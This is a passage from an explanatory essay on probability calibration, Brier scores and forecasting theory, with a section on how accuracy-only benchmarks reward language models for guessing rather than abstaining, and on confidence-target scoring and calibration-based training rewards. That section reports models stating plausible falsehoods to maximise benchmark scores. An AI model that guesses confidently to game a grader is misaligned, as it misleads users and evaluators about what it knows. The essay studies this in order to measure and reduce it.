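For the original scores, the miscalibration is 0 and the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The resolution is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.18.

| Scores for the 800 and the 1,200 | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
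| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Even the backwards scores have a resolution of 0.06, because they still divide the population into the same two sets. Anyone who learned the true rate for each set could correct the scores. The system that gives everyone 0.4 cannot be improved this way, because it puts all 2,000 people in one set.

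Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the difference between calibration and accuracy with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, and another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third says 75 percent on rainy days and 25 percent on dry days. This forecaster has recognized the pattern but is miscalibrated, with a Brier score of 0.0625. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, not calibration alone.

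### What calibration offers someone who acts on a score

The rule of flagging a person when p exceeds F / (F + M) assumes that the scores are calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025) give a more general justification in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. They prove that if the scores are calibrated and the user knows nothing else about each person, no policy does better on average than treating every score as the true probability.

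The proof goes score by score. The user can't distinguish between people who score 0.7, so she needs the action that works best for them as a group. Calibration means that 70 percent of them are positive, so the best action is the one she would choose for a single person with a 70 percent chance of being positive. The same reasoning applies to every other score. Conversely, if trusting the scores is the best policy for every possible decision, the scores must be calibrated.

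Calibration also protects the user from surprises, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) puts it, because the average loss she expects from the scores is the loss she actually suffers. Suppose again that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so that the threshold is 0.8. With scores of 0.7 and 0.2 she flags nobody and expects 800 misses, which is what happens. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4 she flags 800 people. Counting each miss as 1 and each false alarm as 4, she expects this outcome:

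- 80 false alarms, costing 320
- 480 misses, costing 480
- a total cost of 800

She actually gets 240 false alarms, which cost 960, and 240 misses, which cost 240, for a total of 1,200. Flagging nobody would have cost 800, so she loses 400 by trusting the scores.

However, the guarantee's value depends on how informative the scores are. A user who trusts a constant score of 0.4 can't improve on her policy without more information, even where the original scores would help her avoid many mistakes.

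### Calibration decision loss

Some users can trust scores of 0.9 and 0.4 without losing anything. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, they lead to the same decisions as 0.7 and 0.2. A developer who doesn't know how people will use a system may therefore want to know the worst case. Hu and Wu introduced a measure of it, calibration decision loss, in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). The calculation has four steps:

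1. Take any decision and scale its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Find the average payoff of a user who treats the scores as true probabilities.
3. Find the average payoff of the best policy based on the same scores, chosen by someone who knows the actual rate behind each one.
4. Subtract the first payoff from the second, and take the largest difference over all possible decisions.

With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, a user who trusts the scores and must choose between flagging and not flagging loses the most when the threshold is just below 0.4, which makes a false alarm about two-thirds as bad as a miss. The user then flags all 1,200 people who score 0.4, of whom 960 are negative. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, flagging them produces a loss of about 640, compared with 240 for not flagging them. The difference of 400 is 0.2 per person in the population of 2,000. Adding a third, intermediate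 option can raise the maximum loss slightly, to about 0.22 per person.

Gopalan and Hu show that the calibration decision loss is at least the square of the average gap between score and true rate, and at most twice that gap. Where it falls in that range depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose everyone scores 0.5 but 55 percent are positive. A user who predicts "negative" for everyone is right 45 percent of the time instead of a possible 55 percent, a loss of 0.10. Now suppose the scores range evenly from 0.05 to 1 and each is 0.05 too high. Whatever the user's threshold, the error changes the decision for only a few people near it, and her loss is less than 0.003.

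The measure is hard to estimate from data. In a sample where every person has a different score, each score has only one outcome behind it, so the best policy in hindsight appears to be one that knew every outcome in advance. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give an example in which a perfectly calibrated system appears to have a loss of at least 1/9, however large the sample. Their remedy is for users to round the scores first, so that many people share each value and their outcomes can be used to estimate a rate. They prove that a new measure based on this idea limits the loss of users who respond in a suitable way and can be estimated from a sample of reasonable size.

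Careless binning of scores can distort the measured calibration error. Suppose half of a population always turns out negative and scores 0.499, while the other half always turns out positive and scores 0.501. An auditor who divides the range into ten equal bins puts the halves in different bins and finds a calibration error of nearly one half. With eleven bins, both halves land in the middle one and the measured error is zero. Gopalan and Hu use this kind of case to criticize the usual practice, and it is a good reason to distrust a calibration error reported without an explanation of the binning.

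### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid noted that a forecaster who knows only how often it rains can be calibrated by announcing that rate every day. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run even without knowing that rate, regardless of the weather.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed method, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain only when the forecast is below 50 percent. It then always rains after low forecasts and never after high ones. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random.

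One simple method is to choose randomly between neighboring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on more than 40 percent of the days with a 40 percent forecast and on less than 50 percent of the days with a 50 percent forecast. The forecaster tosses a weighted coin to decide which to use. Rain would worsen the record at 40 but improve it at 50, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right weights, the expected effects nearly cancel, so the errors grow more slowly than the number of days. Such a pair always exists unless some forecast already matches its record, because it can't rain on less than 0 percent or more than 100 percent of days.

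The method requires no knowledge of meteorology, so a record of good calibration is weak evidence of expertise. A forecaster who used it would also have to ignore whatever he knew about the weather.

A forecaster's confidence in his own calibration is also not much evidence that he is calibrated. Dawid proved that if someone's beliefs obey the laws of probability, and he updates them on each day's outcome, he must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid saw this as a problem for Bayesian theory. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day has an even chance of exceeding, and 80 percent of the days turn out warmer than the temperature he named. He must still give even odds the next time, and can't conclude that his forecasts run too low.

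Dawid doubted that any set of prior beliefs could justify this certainty by being calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. In a simple counterexample, the true chance of rain is 50 percentage points above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and 100 percent minus the forecast otherwise. It then rains 80 percent of the time after a forecast of 30 percent, and 10 percent of the time after a forecast of 90 percent. No forecast matches the rate of rain that follows it, so the forecaster is never calibrated despite being certain of it. This doesn't contradict Foster and Vohra, because in their game the opponent must choose the weather before the forecaster randomly selects a forecast.

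### Calibration and lost information

Calibration depends on what information the score retains. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected error under a proper scoring rule into miscalibration, information lost when the system reduces a person's features to a score, and uncertainty that remains even when the features are known. For the constant score of 0.4, these parts are 0, 0.06 and 0.18, which add up to the Brier score of 0.24. A calibration test detects only miscalibration, so it would pass both this system and the original one, even though this system gives a person a score of 0.4 and the original gives the same person 0.7.

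A score that is calibrated over a whole population can also be miscalibrated for groups within it. The constant score is too low for group A, where half the people are positive, and too high for group B, where 30 percent are. Gopalan and Hu describe a similar risk for patients with an unusual medical history. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within many overlapping groups.

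### Where accuracy and calibration conflict

In principle, the most accurate predictor is also calibrated. Under a proper scoring rule, the best possible predictor gives each person a score equal to q, the true rate among people with the same features. Everyone who scores 0.7 then belongs to a group with a true rate of 70 percent, as calibration requires. Correcting a miscalibrated system also makes it more accurate. Changing scores of 0.9 and 0.4 back to 0.7 and 0.2 lowers the Brier score by 0.04, which is the system's mean squared calibration error.

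That correction uses outcomes that a forecaster doesn't have yet, but Foster and Hart show how to do almost as well in real time. Before announcing a 70 percent chance of rain, the forecaster checks how often it rained on earlier days with that forecast. If it rained on 40 percent of them, the forecaster announces 40 percent instead. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least about as much as the original forecasts' miscalibration, whatever the weather.

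In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart prove that a forecasting method that is calibrated by the usual squared measure is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. Accuracy comparisons depend more on the choice of rule, since the ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can change from one such rule to another.

#### Limited models

Accuracy and calibration can conflict when the developer restricts the form of the model. Suppose equal numbers of defendants have zero, one and two earlier arrests, and their re-arrest rates are 10, 10 and 70 percent. The straight line that minimizes the Brier score gives them scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. None of these scores matches the actual rate, and the Brier score is 0.15. The only calibrated straight line is flat, at 0.3 for everyone, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.21. If the developer can relabel the first line's scores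 as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the predictions become calibrated and the Brier score falls to 0.13.

Researchers face a similar choice when they predict numerical results. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compares models that predict the result of a repeated experiment and put an interval around the prediction. The intervals are calibrated if they contain the result as often as intended, such as 95 percent of the time for a 95 percent interval. No model was best at both accuracy and calibration. In ManyBabies 1, a study of infants by many laboratories, the model with the most accurate predictions had intervals that contained the results more often than intended. Another model's intervals were calibrated, but its predictions were less accurate. In a later study from the same project, some intervals were so wide that they were largely uninformative, much like a constant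 risk score.

#### Compressed scores

Developers often reduce detailed predictions to a few categories, as Northpointe did with its low, medium and high labels. The result can be perfectly calibrated if each category is assigned its actual outcome rate, but it is less accurate whenever a category mixes people whose rates differ. In simulations by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, relabeling the scores removed nearly all the miscalibration but left the information loss almost unchanged. Coarser scores increased that loss, while adding a second relevant feature to the model reduced it substantially. To reduce this loss, a developer therefore needs a better model or a finer score rather than further calibration.

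#### Averaged models

Averaging several models often improves accuracy, but it can destroy calibration even if every model is calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two models that each score people 0.25 or 0.75. All four combinations are equally common:

| First score | Second score | Average | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
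| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |

Each model alone is calibrated. For instance, among the people the first model scores at 0.25, half have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 50 percent, so the overall rate is 25 percent. The average is miscalibrated at both ends because two low scores or two high scores are stronger evidence than one, but averaging them leaves the score unchanged. Yet its Brier score is lower, at 0.156 compared with 0.188 for either model. Relabeling the averages as 0, 0.5 and 1 restores calibration and lowers the Brier score further, to 0.125.

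Relabeling is less reliable with limited data because the developer has to estimate the true rates. When Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tried it on German credit records, it improved the logarithmic score of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55. But it worsened the score of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, from 0.52 to 0.63, and the score of the two models averaged together from 0.52 to 0.75. Developers should therefore test a correction on new cases before adopting it.

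#### Grading by hit rate or ranking

The choice of measure can create a conflict between accuracy and calibration even when better scores are available. A developer judged by hit rate or AUC gains nothing by correcting scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.2, and a buyer can't tell from a table of AUCs which systems are calibrated. A language model graded by hit rate can even get a better grade by guessing when it is uncertain.

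## How grading by accuracy rewards guessing in language models

Developers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

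### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average. A guess never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. The same is true for a model with a search engine whenever the search finds nothing.

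Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may earn less than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

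| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The argument shows which behavior earns the best score, but not that training produces it. *TruthRL* (2025) provides some direct evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. It reports that when abstentions and wrong answers earned the same reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. When wrong answers earned −1 and abstentions 0, the model continued to abstain on some questions.

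### Errors from pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that this stage leads to some false statements even if everything in the text is true.

Their proof links writing true statements to a yes-or-no problem, judging whether a statement is true. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Anyone can use a language model as the judge by checking how likely it is to produce each statement. If there are E possible falsehoods, the judge accepts a statement when that probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. It can go wrong in two ways:

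- It may accept some share a of the falsehoods. Since each of these has a probability above 1/E, together they make up at least a share a of what the model writes.
- It may reject true statements that make up a share r of the text. If the model produces low-probability statements as often as they occur in the text, a share r of its output also consists of rejected statements. With V true statements in all, the true ones among them account for at most V/E of the output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of that share is false.

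The model's error rate is therefore at least a + r − V/E. The judge's error rate is (a + r)/2, because each kind of item makes up half the test. So

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ,

where δ measures how far the model departs from producing low-probability statements at the right rate.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the true one. This makes a 0 and r 1, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

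For facts like these, which follow no pattern, the expected error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays do, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They rely on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once. Their formal bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training samples, and some smaller terms. This main term is about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million samples and 12 points for one million.

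The inequality holds for any model, but it is not very informative unless δ is small and plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. Kalai and colleagues expect a small δ because pretraining minimizes the logarithmic score. If δ were large, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve that score. A small δ is a form of calibration, but it concerns how often the model produces a text, not whether its stated confidence in an answer is right. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated in this sense.

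The proof therefore doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable. A program could answer questions from a stored list, do arithmetic with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can teach a language model to abstain, but developers have little reason to do this if it lowers the model's benchmark scores.

### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. The grader chooses a confidence target t, then gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns, on average,

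p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. It is the same threshold rule as for flagging people, with F = t/(1 − t) and M = 1. The table shows what a model can expect from answering 100 questions if its confidence is calibrated:

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Points at 30% confidence | Points at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 30 | 80 |
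| 0.5 | 1 | −40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −180 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −600 | −100 |

If the model answers 100 questions at 30 percent confidence, it gets 30 right and 70 wrong. With a target of t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model scores 30 − 210 = −180. Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for that target as 2, but their formula gives 3.

Older versions of the American SAT also deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add an open rubric, in which every question states the confidence target and the penalty. Without one, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and the ranking depends on a target they don't know. On the SimpleQA results above, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes o4-mini once the target t exceeds about 4 percent. Kalai and colleagues also want confidence targets in the benchmarks that developers already use, because a few extra hallucination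 tests have little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing.

### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalize wrong answers. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason as Kalai and colleagues, that scoring without a penalty encourages models to attempt every question. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports three main results for each model:

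- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions, and it is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. This matches a confidence target of 0.5.

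In October and November 2026, the firm published these hallucination rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and its hallucination rate together imply that it answered about 65 percent of the questions correctly and 17 percent wrongly. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Gemini had the best net score of any model, although it answered fewer questions correctly than Opus.

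High accuracy doesn't reliably come with a low hallucination rate. At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Command A+ had the three lowest hallucination rates. Yet a developer can reduce guessing without giving up accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate. The later figure of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

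The test also counts toward the firm's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 percent of the index and avoiding hallucination 5 percent. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. One more right answer would add 0.1 points to its index, and one wrong answer would subtract 0.125, so a guess raises its expected index only if its confidence is above about 56 percent. But HLE-Diamond, another test with a 10 percent weight, grades answers only as right or wrong.

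### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also change the reward during training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. This penalty is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability p that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

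Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared gap, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Other rewards don't encourage honest confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) criticizes one based on the unsquared gap between confidence and a measure of accuracy, because it isn't proper.

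Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for training on correctness alone, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other benchmarks, accuracy was slightly higher (56.2 against 53.9 percent) and the gap was 0.21 instead of 0.46. When they trained one version on mathematics after a short warm-up on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, it became markedly less accurate on other subjects.

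This reward is closely related to confidence targets. Multiplying the scores for a target t by 1 − t makes a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer then earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one loses q²/2. These amounts are half the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar derivation to train a small model on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, the model had a calibration error of 0.18 and an accuracy of 39.5 percent, compared with 0.56 and 36.1 percent after ordinary training.

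Wu and colleagues had less success when they stated a target, t, in each question and applied the matching penalty. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often when t was 0. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a common training method. It samples several responses to a question, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half the responses are abstentions and half are wrong, the rewards are 0 and −1 when t is 0.5, and 0 and −9 when t is 0.9. Both pairs become +1 and −1 after this adjustment, so the model gets no signal that the penalty for errors has increased.

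He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target. When it had to answer every question, its average accuracy was 46.6 percent, compared with 47.1 percent for a model trained only on correctness.

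These experiments suggest that models can become better calibrated without losing much accuracy, though the models tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The benefits also varied by subject. On SimpleQA, He and colleagues' larger model fell short of the target accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points on the questions it answered, about the same as after ordinary training.

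### Abstaining too much

A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A buyer who looked only at that number could choose a model that is harmless but not very useful.

Confidence targets penalize excessive caution as well as guessing. With t = 0.5, a model that would be right 80 percent of the time gives up 60 points on every 100 questions by not answering. With t = 0.9, the same model earns 0 by not answering and −100 by answering everything, so a benchmark with only one high target could favor a model that never answers. Testing at several targets makes excessive caution easier to detect. Wu and colleagues also suggest making the model answer the questions it skipped. If more than a share t of those answers are right, the model was too cautious.

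### Choosing the target

The right target depends on how much a mistake would harm the user. Someone checking the dose of a medicine may want a very high t, while someone looking for ideas may prefer a long list with a few mistakes. In programming, a failed attempt often does little harm because a test will catch it. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm in each application, but consider this impractical for a benchmark. They argue that a stated target is useful even if it is arbitrary, because a model that can follow any target can serve users with different needs.

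That answer works only if models adjust their caution and users tell them what they need. Otherwise a buyer has to choose between models with fixed levels of caution. By the estimates above, Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice for users with a target below about 0.35, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for users with a higher target.

The scoring also does not allow for useful answers between a precise claim and "I don't know". Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would be true and informative, but a grader looking for an exact date would give it no credit. The penalty is also the same for a date one day off as for an invented medical fact.

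If a model states its confidence, users can choose t themselves and ignore answers with confidence below it. But that confidence has to be calibrated for the questions they ask. The model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.46 on SimpleQA, down from 0.82 before training but still far too large for users to rely on its stated confidence.

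## What a probability says about one person

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. If a system is calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people who score 0.2 turn out positive. But each person either turns out positive or doesn't, and neither result shows whether 0.2 was the right number for that person. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure an individual probability directly, because nobody can repeat one person's next year many times and average the results.

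### The reference class problem

In the example population, 800 members of group B score 0.2, and 160 of them are positive. Suppose half of the 800 have a job, and 40 of them are positive, a rate of 0.1. Among the 400 without a job, 120 are positive, a rate of 0.3. A system that doesn't use employment can give everyone 0.2, while one that does can give 0.1 to people with a job and 0.3 to people without one. Both systems are calibrated, but their scores differ for all 800 people. Gopalan and Hu see no contradiction in such cases, since the two systems average over different sets of people, but *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses the problem to question calibration as a test of fairness.

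The finer score is more accurate. It lowers the Brier score for these 800 people from 0.16 to 0.15, so it is tempting to call it a person's real risk. But suppose that half of them are also under 30, and that age and work together give the rates below, with 200 people in each of the four inner cells:

| | 30 or over | Under 30 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No job | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
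| Everyone | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A 25-year-old man with a job has a risk of 0.1 when classed as employed, 0.3 when classed as under 30, and 0.2 when classed as both. Adding another feature, such as where he lives, could change the number again. Each number is the rate in a different set of similar cases, called a reference class. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the problem that a person belongs to many reference classes, which give different probabilities.

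One way to estimate a person's risk is to use the rate in the narrowest available class of similar people. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within 12 months. An insurer can match Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits, then add his diet and exercise. Each detail leaves fewer matches, until only Sam remains, and the death rate in a class of one is either 0 or 1. The rate might stabilize before that point, at a value Dawid calls "deep" risk, but he finds little evidence that it does. Systems that use a patient's genome or a borrower's browsing history reach a class of one almost immediately.

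Sometimes there is no narrowest class to choose. In another of Dawid's examples, Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his own failure rate on other exams, or other students' failure rate on this one. Both rates are relevant, and neither class contains the other.

### What an individual risk could be

On a frequency view, a risk is the rate in a class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) suggests making the class part of every probability. John Smith would then have a probability of living to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption, but no probability of living to 61 without reference to a class. This removes the question of which number is the true one, but Smith still has to decide which number to use when he buys a pension.

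Others treat the risk as a degree of belief, which can be expressed as betting odds. A doctor can then use everything she knows about a patient without putting him in a class. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that such beliefs are still connected to frequencies. Suppose a teacher regards her students as exchangeable, meaning that the order in which she learns their results makes no difference to her. She must then expect the failure rate to settle at some value in the long run, and if she learned that value, she should use it as each student's probability of failing. But once she hears that Karl is unusually bright, she can no longer treat him as exchangeable with the others. She still has to choose a class, because she has to judge which students are relevantly alike.

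Hájek argues that every major interpretation of probability either faces the reference class problem or avoids it only by giving no guidance. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors avoid such difficulties by reading probabilities as degrees of belief about individual cases. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that Fuller misidentifies the problem and so doesn't solve it.

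A risk might instead be an objective chance, a physical feature of the person's situation, like a coin's tendency to land heads. The philosopher David Lewis held that anyone who learns that an event has a 0.6 chance, and nothing else, should be 60% confident that it will happen. His principle doesn't provide a way to find that chance, and we can't determine it from outcomes. If 160 of 800 people are positive, each may have had a chance of 0.2, or those 160 may have been certain to be positive and the rest certain not to be. Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist.

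Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which combines a simplified description of the case with a rule that turns the description into a number. This applies even to roulette, where equal odds for every number depend on ignoring how the wheel spins. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used information about the spin to make better predictions in casinos.

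Höltgen considers a method useful when it is calibrated on the sets of cases that matter to the user. Adding up the predictions for such a set then gives the number of positives to expect. For example, 40 people at 0.1 and 20 people at 0.3 should include 4 + 6 = 10 positives. If each positive causes the user the same loss, she also knows the total loss, without knowing who the ten will be. On this account, the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because different methods serve different purposes.

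Calibration is more useful to an insurer than to a patient. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, and she had both breasts removed as a precaution. Dawid traces the number to a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for women with a mutation in either of two genes. Höltgen thinks Jolie could rightly call it her own risk, provided she recognized that it depended on a model. But she had only one decision to make, and Höltgen concedes that nobody can count on calibration over so few cases. A good calibration record gives some reason to trust the next prediction, though perhaps not enough for a serious decision.

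Dawid reaches a similar position by starting from probability as personal belief. He holds that a forecaster should state her own probability, and that others should test her forecasts against outcomes in many groups. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information, and both remain calibrated on every set of cases that this information can pick out, their forecasts must grow closer together in the long run. This gives forecasts a shared standard without assuming that true individual risks exist. The result holds only in the limit, so changing one person's forecast would never make a forecaster fail the test. A forecaster with more information may also correctly give different numbers that average to the coarser ones, as 0.1 and 0.3 average to 0.2. For parole, Dawid suggests that the law could list the characteristics to consider. This would make forecasts less detailed but checkable,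 though it leaves open whether such a forecast justifies keeping someone in prison.

### Sources of uncertainty

A risk of 0.2 can be uncertain in several ways. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, distinguish four:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains under the best possible model. Two patients with identical features can have different outcomes.
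- Estimation uncertainty arises because developers train a model on a limited sample, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores.
- Model uncertainty comes from developers' choices, such as the type of algorithm and the features it uses.
- Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between places and times in how staff measure things and which patients they see.

People easily confuse uncertainty about an outcome with uncertainty about its probability. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) imagined a card player who wins unless he draws a diamond, and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 99 percent for his chance of winning a single deal. Dawid rejects the calculation because the probability is exactly 75 percent and only the result is unknown.

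Aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the features available. A developer who knows only about the jobs of the 400 people at 0.1 can't reduce the uncertainty about them, but one who also knows their ages can tell that half of them have no risk. Gopalan and Hu note that a large squared error may mean that the outcome is random or that it follows a pattern too complex for the models in use.

Barreñada and colleagues measured the other three kinds with models that estimate whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. They set aside 100 real patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and varied how they trained the models:

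- 33 modeling approaches, including logistic regression and random forests
- six ways of defining measurements and filling in missing data
- three hospitals as the source of the training patients, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö

The researchers trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models, and repeated this with larger samples of synthetic patients modeled on the real ones. For each test patient, they found the range containing the middle 95 percent of the risk estimates. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk reached 10 percent, a common threshold for specialized surgery.

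| What varied | Training patients | Average range for one patient | Models disagreeing with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | 400 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Only the sample | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Sample, model, data and hospital | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the estimation uncertainty but did little to reduce the other uncertainty. For one patient, the predicted probability of malignancy had a range of 0.99 across models, from almost certainly benign to almost certainly malignant. A confidence interval from a single study usually reflects only sampling uncertainty, so it would miss most of this variation.

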